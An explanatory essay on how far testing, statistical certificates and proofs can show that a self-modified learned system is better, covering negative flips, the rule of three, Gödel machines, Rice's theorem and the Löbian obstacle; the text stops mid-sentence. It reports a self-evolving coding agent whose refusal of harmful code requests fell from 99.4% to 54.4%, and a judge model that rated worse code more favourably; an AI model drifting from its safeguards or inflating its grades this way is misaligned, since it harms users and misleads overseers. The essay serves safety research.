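# Verifying that self-modifications improve a learned system: the limits of testing and the partial guarantees available

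## What it means for a modified system to be better

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Image classifiers, spam filters and large language models are learned systems. Developers often change them by training on newer data, enlarging the network or rewriting the software around it. Some systems now propose and install such changes themselves. Either way, a person or an automatic rule has to decide whether the changed version should replace the current one. That decision depends on what "better" means and what evidence could show that the new version is better.

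### The parts that can change

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the arrangement of those numbers into layers and connections. The training procedure consists of the data, the objective and the optimisation settings that produce the weights. The harness around a language model consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code through which the model receives a task and acts on it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four components, which respectively manage what the model sees of its earlier work, control the loop of planning and acting, turn the model's text into commands and file edits, and run checks before a task ends. Developers can edit any of these components without changing the weights.

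The same problem can lead to changes in different parts of a system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add a line to its own prompt that requires tests before submission, which would change how it works on later tasks. It could revise the rule that selects examples for its training, which would change its weights after the next training run. Or it could revise the procedure by which it invents such selection rules, which would have effects only in later rounds of improvement. A reminder that applies to a single submission does not count as a modification, because it does not persist.

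Working systems already make persistent changes to themselves. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model with fixed weights edit the harness it runs in. Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite their own code. Systems of this kind change their weights less often, but MASS, described by Pu and colleagues, alternates between searching for better workflows and retraining its own model.

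### The population score

The version now in use is the incumbent. The changed version that someone proposes to put in its place is the candidate, and the rule that accepts or rejects candidates is the gate. A gate needs some quantity to compare. Let r(s, x) stand for the score that system s earns on task x, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let D stand for the distribution of tasks that the system will meet. The population score is the expected score over that distribution:

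J(s) = E[r(s, x)], with x drawn from D.

If the system's answers vary from run to run, the expectation averages over that variation too. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this definition for any score between 0 and 1. They count a candidate as an improvement only if J(candidate) − J(incumbent) is above zero, so accepting a candidate that ties is a mistake. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal of harness improvement with the same kind of expectation, but they also limit how much text the model may process per task and require the harness to pass the gate. Without the limit, a harness could raise its score by using many times more computation on every task.

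J is only as good as the choice of r and D. If the score comes from an unreliable judge, J can go up while the quality that people care about goes down. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which code reviews written by a model grew more favourable as the code got worse. Since D almost always contains more tasks than anyone can run, developers estimate J from a test.

### Four claims

A developer who calls a candidate better may be making any of four claims.

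- Higher average: J(candidate) is greater than J(incumbent).
- No loss on any input: for every task x that D can produce, r(candidate, x) is at least r(incumbent, x).
- Preserved property: some stated requirement that the incumbent meets, such as refusing to write malicious code, still holds for the candidate.
- Better later changes: if the candidate takes charge of the next round of modifications, its successors will be better than those the incumbent would have produced.

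Suppose that D consists of 1,000 equally likely tasks, so J can be calculated exactly. The incumbent solves 900 of them and the candidate solves 920. The candidate has the higher average, but it may still fail some tasks that the incumbent solves.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 885 | 15 |
| Incumbent wrong | 35 | 65 |

The candidate gains 35 tasks and loses 15, so J rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The 15 losses are negative flips, inputs that the incumbent handles correctly and the candidate gets wrong. The change in J always equals the rate of gains minus the rate of losses (here 3.5% − 1.5% = 2%), so the two averages alone don't determine how many losses there were. Scores of 900 and 920 would also fit a candidate that gained 20 tasks and lost none, or one that gained 100 and lost 80.

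The average is the wrong summary for anyone who depends on the lost tasks. If 10% of a customer's tasks are of the kind the candidate lost and 3.5% are of the kind it gained, the update lowers that customer's average by 6.5 percentage points, even though J over D went up.

The term "negative flip" comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), in which Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied updates to image classifiers. They trained two copies of one network on the same images, differing only in their random starting weights. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses split evenly, replacing one copy with the other produces negative flips on 5.2% of all test images, which the old copy classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152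 still produced negative flips on 3% of images. In another experiment, they penalised a new network for departing from the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

Published rates are not directly comparable because they use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, which gives 15/1,000, or 1.5%, in the worked example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives 15/900, or about 1.7%. The two rates differ more when the old model is weak. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, to a question about the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 answered the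 howler monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that grade search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the reference grades more often overall than version 3.1, but under one prompt it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older model had graded correctly.

A gate that compares averages lets such candidates through. The Self-Harness gate, for example, measures pass rates on two sets of tasks and accepts an edit if neither rate falls and at least one rises. On a set like the one in the table, it would accept the candidate despite its 15 losses.

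Requiring no loss on any input is much stricter, but it still does not guarantee a higher average, since an exact copy of the incumbent would satisfy it. The requirement must also account for randomness, because a language model that samples its words may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next without being modified. Sheng and Lu avoid this problem by having each model always choose its most probable next word. If the deployed system samples, the comparison has to be between probabilities of success on each input, which take repeated runs to estimate.

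A modified system can lose a required property without its score falling. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes loss of accuracy from loss of robustness. A new classifier may label every ordinary image as well as the old one did but misclassify a slightly and maliciously altered image that the old one got right. If D contains only ordinary images, that candidate has no negative flips. If the score measures the property on every relevant input, a candidate that does no worse on any of them keeps the property, but developers often state requirements because the score leaves them out.

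Refusal of harmful requests is the usual example for language models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) put a coding agent through three rounds of software-repair tasks, during which it distilled strategies from its past attempts into a memory while its weights stayed fixed. Before the rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests in a separate benchmark of harmful code. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A gate that scored only software repair would not have detected this change.

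*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of evolved and unevolved agents do not trace the failures to particular self-modifications rather than to chance or some other factor. This matters a good deal for repairing the process, but less for a gate that accepts or rejects the candidate as it stands, because a candidate that refuses little more than half of such requests fails the requirement whatever the cause.

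Nor does a preserved property say anything about performance. A system that refuses every request keeps its refusal record perfectly and solves nothing.

The claim that a modification will lead to better later changes concerns a different skill from performing the task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not thereby learn to edit its own code. The paper measures the second skill with improvement@k. The part of the system that makes modifications is held fixed and produces up to k new agents for a task, and the score is how far the best of them beats the starting agent on held-out tests. The paper applied this measure to agents from earlier runs of a customised Darwin Gödel Machine, which had improved at predicting paper acceptances and designing reward functions for robots. When these agents had to produce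 new agents that grade olympiad mathematics, the measured improvement with k = 50 was about zero. Coding is a partial exception, since the task and self-modification draw on similar abilities. But even among coding agents, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

The claim that a system has become better at improving itself takes more resources to test than other claims of improvement. According to Pu and colleagues, a developer has to run the revised and unrevised improvement procedures from comparable starting states with comparable resources, then judge the updates each produces. Otherwise an apparent gain may come from extra computation or a better starting point.

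### Tests, certificates and proofs

The strength of the evidence is separate from the strength of the claim. If a test shows that the candidate solved 920 of 1,000 tasks, that result depends on little beyond correct grading, but it covers only those 1,000 tasks.

Suppose now that the 1,000 tasks are a random sample from a much larger D. A statistical certificate is a claim that J itself rose, not just performance on the sample. The method that produces it has a known limit on how often it will approve a candidate that is no improvement, though any single certificate may still be wrong. The limit depends on how the developer collected the data. In the simplest version that Wu and colleagues give, the developer freezes the candidate before drawing fresh, independent tasks from D, so that the tasks that helped to choose the candidate are not also used to certify it.

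A proof derives its conclusion from stated premises, so it has no statistical error rate. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would change its own code only after proving the change useful. The premises of a proof can still be wrong, because the formal requirement may not capture what people wanted or the mathematical model may not match the software that runs.

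Some kinds of evidence cannot establish some claims. A single negative flip refutes the claim of no loss on any input, so the test in the example shows that the candidate fails that standard. A sample without flips would not prove the claim, but it could support the weaker claim that flips are rare, and the developer would then have to say what rate is acceptable.

### One checkpoint or the procedure behind it

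A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from one training run. Suppose an automated training loop tries a lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) and produces a new checkpoint that scores higher. The developer can adopt that checkpoint, or adopt the lower learning rate for all future training. Wu and colleagues point out that these decisions need different evidence.

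The developer certifies the checkpoint by scoring it and the incumbent on newly sampled tasks, so the uncertainty comes from which tasks are drawn. Certifying the procedure requires training new systems, several under the old rule and several under the new one, and comparing their scores. The uncertainty then comes from variation between training runs, and each observation requires a pair of runs. Testing the one checkpoint on ten thousand more questions would provide almost no evidence about the learning rate, because all the results would come from a single run. The two identically trained networks of Yan and colleagues show how much can vary between runs even when accuracy does not. Certifying the procedure also doesn't certify each checkpoint it produces, because the certificate concerns the expected score over future runs, and an individual checkpoint may still be worse than the incumbent.

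Similarly, a test of a new harness measures how one model performs inside it. Shah and Kathrotia report that a harness tuned for one model often underperforms with another. If a developer certifies a harness and later swaps the model, the combination is a new candidate with no evidence yet in its favour.

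## Why finite testing cannot cover every input

### Counting the inputs

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size that beginners' digit classifiers use, has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. That allows 256^784 different images, or about 10^1888. A computer that checked a billion images per second for the age of the universe would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them. Text also has too many possible inputs to check. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different 100-token prompts.

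Testing only the inputs that make sense would still leave too many to run. Nearly all of these images look like static and nearly all of the prompts are gibberish, but even if only one prompt in 10^400 made sense, 10^100 would remain. Running both versions on every input can show that the modified version does no worse on any of them, but this is feasible only when the input space is very small. A controller that reads twenty on/off switches, for example, has about a million possible inputs.

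### Tests on a grid

A developer could test evenly spaced inputs and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. If an input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, dividing each range into steps of size ε produces (1/ε)^d cells, with one test at the centre of each. With steps of 0.1, an input of two numbers needs 100 tests, an input of six needs a million, and an image of 784 pixels needs 10^784.

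Even a completed grid of tests proves nothing about the inputs between them unless the developer knows how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant gives a limit on this by bounding the change in output for a given change in input. A classifier's margin is the gap between its score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The distance between two images can be measured as the largest difference in any one pixel. If the margin is m at a tested image and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the classifier is also right about every image closer than m/L, assuming those images belong to the same class. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, each test covers a distance of 0.05 in every direction, so the grid points can be slightly less than 0.1 apart. With L = 100, they must be ten times closer together, which raises the number of tests from 10^784 to 10^1568.

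Ordinary software has no useful Lipschitz constant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that programs generally map inputs to outputs discontinuously. Programs fail under non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part tends to fail under too much of an identifiable stress. An engineer who overloads a beam in the laboratory learns something about lighter loads, but a program that handles a hard input may still fail on an easy one. Most neural networks do have a finite Lipschitz constant on numerical inputs, although the best available bound may be too loose to help. Text inputs and the code in a harness reintroduce discontinuity. In text, for example, adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer. Formal verifiers can sometimes avoid the grid by reasoning about a whole region at once.

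### Random samples and the rule of three

Random sampling does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose that a developer draws n tasks independently from the distribution D, and that the system fails on a random task with probability p. The probability that it passes all n is

(1 − p)^n.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. So n clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended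 the rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder of how little a complication rate of zero may mean. For example, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million trials, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, whether there are 10^500 possible prompts or 10^5,000. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure, and a system ten times better still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of missing a fault that appears once in a million tasks. If a candidate shows no negative flips (tasks the current system gets right and the candidate gets wrong) on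 1,000 random tasks, its flip rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The derivation assumes that the developer notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound also reflects the amount of testing more than the quality of the system. If an incumbent has run 3 million trials and a candidate has run 3,000, both without a failure, the candidate's upper bound on the failure rate is a thousand times higher. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare options can lead to incoherent assessments.

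### Very low failure rates

Safety engineers faced this problem long before anyone wanted to certify a language model. Civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

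They also examined two ways to avoid such long testing. The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the debugging record. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard input, so it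 is more likely to make another fail.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 days. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify. Even for those that do, someone still has to determine whether each answer was right.

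Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but it has to come from a source other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t hours of failure-free operation should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to watch for a billion hours first. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put all their available information into the prior, because deliberately cautious default priors can backfire when the results feed into later decisions. Littlewood and Strigini accept the use of priors, but they calculate that someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must have nearly believed that before the test, so the test contributes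 very little to the conclusion.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. In one of their calculations, described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, developers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate. The rule of three gives this figure as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, at a reported 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

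Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message of their first paper was still valid after two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the testing equipment and the method of judging answers then became the main limit. Requirements had also tightened. Designers of a proposed British nuclear reactor wanted its protection system to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the limit on what can be claimed for software depends on the system and the evidence its developers can collect, rejecting a common reading of their first paper that a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, applies to all software.

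### What carries over to a modified version

Failure-free trials are evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. After a modification, the count starts again from zero because the old trials don't sample the new system's behaviour. A system that modified itself every day and had to show a failure rate below one in a million each time would need more than a billion trials a year.

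According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets assessors count past operation only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin reliability and the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how relevant.

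The case for strict testing after a fix is that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to regain confidence is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. They also cite evidence that reliability levels off in some large programs after many fixes, until another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining is less contained than a bug fix because it can alter every weight at once.

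Old evidence carries over if the developer can justify an assumption that links the two versions. The strongest assumption is that the candidate fails only where the incumbent already failed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action, such as shutting down a reactor. Every unsafe failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, so the rate of unsafe failures cannot rise. A filter that can block a coding agent's commands but never issue any is a similar case, although it may also block commands that the task requires. Salako and colleagues still treat the assumption as uncertain, because adding a safety component occasionally makes a system less safe.

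Agreement between the two versions is another possible link. The candidate can fail only where the incumbent fails or where their outputs differ, so

candidate's failure rate ≤ incumbent's failure rate + rate of differing outputs.

A developer doesn't need to know any correct answers to estimate how often the old and new versions disagree, so each trial takes less work. But showing that this rate is at most one in a million still takes about 3 million trials in which the versions agree. Knowledge of the code can reduce the testing further. If a change affects only requests that contain a spreadsheet, the old tests on all other requests remain valid.

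Developers are often only fairly sure that the candidate is no worse than the old system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated the worst-case expected failure rate for such cases. Suppose the old system fails on one demand in 1,000 and an assessor is 90% sure that the candidate is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the candidate always fails, so the expected failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.

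A few tests remove most of that doubt. In a second calculation, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most 0.001 and again 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Ten failure-free tests of the new system bring its worst-case expected failure rate down to 0.0051, and 1,000 bring it down to 0.00104. Further testing barely lowers it, because it never drops below 0.001 unless the assessor also assigns some probability to the old system having no faults.

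Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using one's beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting beliefs about the new one. This seemingly cautious choice can be too optimistic even if one is certain that the new system is no worse. Failure-free tests quickly rule out very high failure rates, but they rule out less if the modification turned those high rates into moderate ones.

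More evidence about the old situation does not always help. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company has driven its cars safely in one city and wants to use them in another, where it expects conditions to be no harder. As safe miles accumulate in the first city, the number required in the second falls at first and may reach zero, but eventually it rises without limit. This happens because the company's stated beliefs do not rule out that the cars are unreliable in the second city precisely if they are extremely reliable in the first, and a very long clean record in the first city gives that possibility more weight.

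### Changed use and deliberate search

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only under D, the distribution that supplied the test tasks. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10 million tasks in D. A test of 3 million tasks has about a 74% chance of containing no such request. If the system then moves to a company where 1% of requests are of that kind, it will fail on 1% of its work, even if it passed every test task.

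A developer can still bound the failure rate in a new setting if they know how much the distribution has changed. If no input is more than k times as likely in the new setting as in the test, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of k, and n trials without a failure bound it at about 3k/n. In the example, k is at least 100,000, so after 3 million trials without a failure the bound is at best 10%. Developers can also make the test harder than actual use. Salako and colleagues describe a test that keeps each type of demand realistic but includes more of the types known to cause failures, so the failure rate in the test should be at least as high as in actual use. This works only if the developer has correctly identified the difficult types.

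A modification can change the distribution of inputs the system receives. Users who find that a coding agent can now handle larger jobs will probably give it more of them, and the earlier test may have included few jobs of that size.

The bound is no longer useful when someone searches for bad inputs, because k then has no useful limit. An attacker needs only one input that works and can use it repeatedly. If a system failed on one in a million of the 10^500 possible prompts, an attacker could succeed with any of 10^494 prompts. Developers can hire people to search first, and every failure they find is real evidence. But if they find none, that shows only that those people did not find one with the methods and time they had.

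### Average performance needs fewer tests

A developer can still measure average performance. For a score between 0 and 1, the 95% margin of error on a mean from n independent tasks is at most about 1/√n. Ten thousand tasks therefore give the population score to within about one percentage point, however many inputs are possible. Testing can also support claims about moderate failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that.

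Average scores are easy to estimate because no single task can change the score by more than 1. The harm from a failure may have no such limit. If one task in a million causes a failure as harmful as a million ordinary errors, those failures add as much to the expected harm as an ordinary error on every task. A test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of including none of the tasks that cause them.

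## Requiring a mathematical proof before every self-modification

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. For example, a mathematician can prove that a program which adds a whole number to itself always returns an even number, using only the program's text and the rules of arithmetic. The conclusion holds for infinitely many inputs. If every self-modification came with such a proof, the gate would not depend on sampled tasks.

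### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that requires a proof before every self-modification. It runs two programs in parallel. One is an ordinary problem solver that turns inputs into actions and may perform poorly at first. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the search program itself.

The search starts from axioms, which are statements a proof may use without justifying them. They include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and they also describe four things.

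- Hardware: how each instruction changes the contents of memory.
- Environment: how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. This can be as loose as "according to some probability distribution in this set" or as strict as complete predictability.
- Utility: the quantity that the machine should maximise. Usually this is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of its life, E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], with the cost of computation taken into account.
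- Initial software: the machine's own starting code. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions that print its own text.

The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, rather than writing out every possible proof in order of length, because a short program can produce a very long proof. Each program w has a probability P(w) that shrinks with its length. In round i, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2^-i, for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. If program w would find the needed proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the task. But it can be enormous. If the language has 64 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 64^20, or about 10^36.

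The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

utility if the machine switches to the new program at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t.

The time t lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the searcher has a proof, a short built-in routine confirms that t has not yet passed, changes a single bit from 0 to 1, waits for t and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may replace the utility function too, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

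### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proves that any switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", in a sense that depends on the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the expected utility of not switching at time t. Not switching means continuing to search, with whatever rewrites the search would later find, rather than keeping the present program for ever.

Suppose the present program would earn 100 if nothing ever changed and a candidate would earn 105. If further search would soon find a rewrite that earns 120, the target theorem is false for the candidate, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching. If further search would find nothing better, the machine may switch. A program that would earn 200 may still exist, but it does not affect the comparison if the searcher would never find a proof in its favour.

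The guarantee therefore depends on the chosen utility, the axioms and the initial searcher. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. For example, a hardware description can omit a fault in the memory chips and still be consistent, but proofs that use that description may fail on the real machine.

Within those limits, the guarantee is unusually broad. Utility is counted until the end of the machine's life, so a proof that switching is better must account for everything the new program will later do to itself. The proof therefore covers the claim that a modification leads to better later modifications, which takes a lot of resources to test. Performance on some tasks may still get worse, unless the designer chooses a utility function that rules this out.

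### Why nobody has built one

No full implementation exists. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers this kind of search optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine without changing its results, it can prove that the change is worth making without calculating the utility of either option. Schmidhuber also expects small rewrites to be easier to prove useful than complete ones.

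The target theorems that matter for learned systems are much harder to prove. To prove that new weights will label photographs more accurately, the searcher would need axioms about which photographs the system will receive and what they show, and nobody knows how to write those down. Schmidhuber replies to doubts about uncertainty that one can simply add the axioms of probability. Those axioms let the machine reason from a distribution, but they don't determine which distribution is right. That is an empirical question, so the uncertainty that comes from testing on a sample remains, now in the environment axioms. Even if the environment is settled, verifying a fixed network is hard.

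Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would also have to ignore some changes that would help it, because it could not prove that they would. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes on weaker evidence than proof, and some of those changes are good. Later designs that borrow the name have dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores, and the statistical Gödel machine relies on statistical tests.

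### Rice's theorem and the harmless edit

A less demanding gate would check only whether an edit does any harm, rather than whether it raises utility over a lifetime. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a fully general test even for this. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given semantic property, meaning one that depends only on what the program outputs for each input and not on how its text is written. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

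The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

No gate can determine, for every edit to the incumbent, whether the edited version still gives the same answers. For any program M and input w, one can edit the incumbent so that it first runs M on w, discards the result, and then proceeds as before. If M stops on w, the edited version gives the same answers as before, only later. If M never stops, the edited version never answers anything. A gate that worked for every edit could therefore be used to determine whether M stops on w for every M and w, which no algorithm can do.

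The argument assumes that the gate must judge every possible edit, including one that contains an arbitrary program M. A gate can instead require a proof with each edit, check it mechanically, and reject the edit if the proof is missing or wrong. If its rules of inference are sound and its axioms are true, such a gate never accepts a harmful edit. It also rejects some harmless ones. Rice's theorem shows that some of these rejections are unavoidable, but they may not matter much. A programmer who replaces x × 2 with x + x can supply the proof in one line, and one who inserts a loop whose behavior is unclear can be asked to rewrite it.

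Yampolskiy draws the same distinction. He applies Rice's theorem to a search through arbitrary programs and says that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. A neural network with fixed weights and a fixed input size always finishes after a known number of steps, so in principle a computer could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input, but in practice there are too many to try. A coding agent that can write and run arbitrary programs is closer to the case the theorem covers, although a time limit on each run makes its behaviour finite too.

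### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that builds a successor and lets it make its own decisions would have to approve the successor's future choices in advance, so checking one edit at a time is not enough. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting with shared axioms, trusting the later agents means being able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

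Löb's theorem limits this kind of trust. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let A be any statement. The theorem states that T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only if T already proves A. A consistent system doesn't prove every statement, so T can't prove this sentence for every A, even though the sentence only expresses confidence in T's own proofs.

1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then A".
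2. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and by step 1 it can then derive A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves A".
3. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then A".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. By step 3, T also proves A.

If A is a false statement such as 0 = 1, a system that proved "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" would also prove A. Yampolskiy says informally that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

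Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. Before it can build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, it has to prove that for every action, if the successor proves it safe in T, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. So it would have to examine the successor's actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building something that can handle situations the agent has not foreseen.

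The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that requires proofs from approving a successor that reasons exactly as carefully as it does. This is a different and more troublesome problem than incompleteness, which makes the agent miss some safe changes because they have no proof. A designer might accept that limitation. A counterpart of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the obstacle does not depend on assuming unlimited computing power.

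### Ways round the obstacle

The agent can give its successor a weaker system of axioms, one that T can prove sound, but the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system. If the supply of systems is finite, each rewrite reduces what the agent can prove until it can prove nothing, which works against the goal of improving the agent.

Another approach keeps the proof checker outside the part of the system that changes. People decide to trust the axioms, and a fixed checker requires a proof for each modification. No version of the system then has to prove that the checker is sound. But because the checker never changes, the system cannot move to stronger axioms on its own.

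Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the wider problem, which they called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict every action of a successor would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent with a smarter successor has to reason about it abstractly, from its design and aims. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They used proof-based agents because formal logic was the best available model of abstract reasoning, whereas standard models of expected utility assume that the agent can work out its successor's behaviour in detail.

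Trusting successors too much also causes a problem, which researchers call the procrastination paradox. If a change is as desirable tomorrow as today, and the agent is sure that a later version will make it, the agent can justify waiting. Each later version can reason the same way, so the system may postpone a provably good change forever, as Yampolskiy notes.

An agent that reasons with probabilities can consider a successor's conclusions very likely to be true without proving that they always are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not block such agents. Armstrong did not show that they would preserve their properties from one version to the next. The paper sketches basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which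 an agent chooses whole policies in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. These agents are mathematical idealisations, so the results do not certify any existing network, but they weaken the case for treating Löb's theorem as a general barrier to self-improvement.

### Errors that add up

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting proofs despite all this was the number of modifications that a self-improving system might make. If each modification has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n modifications is

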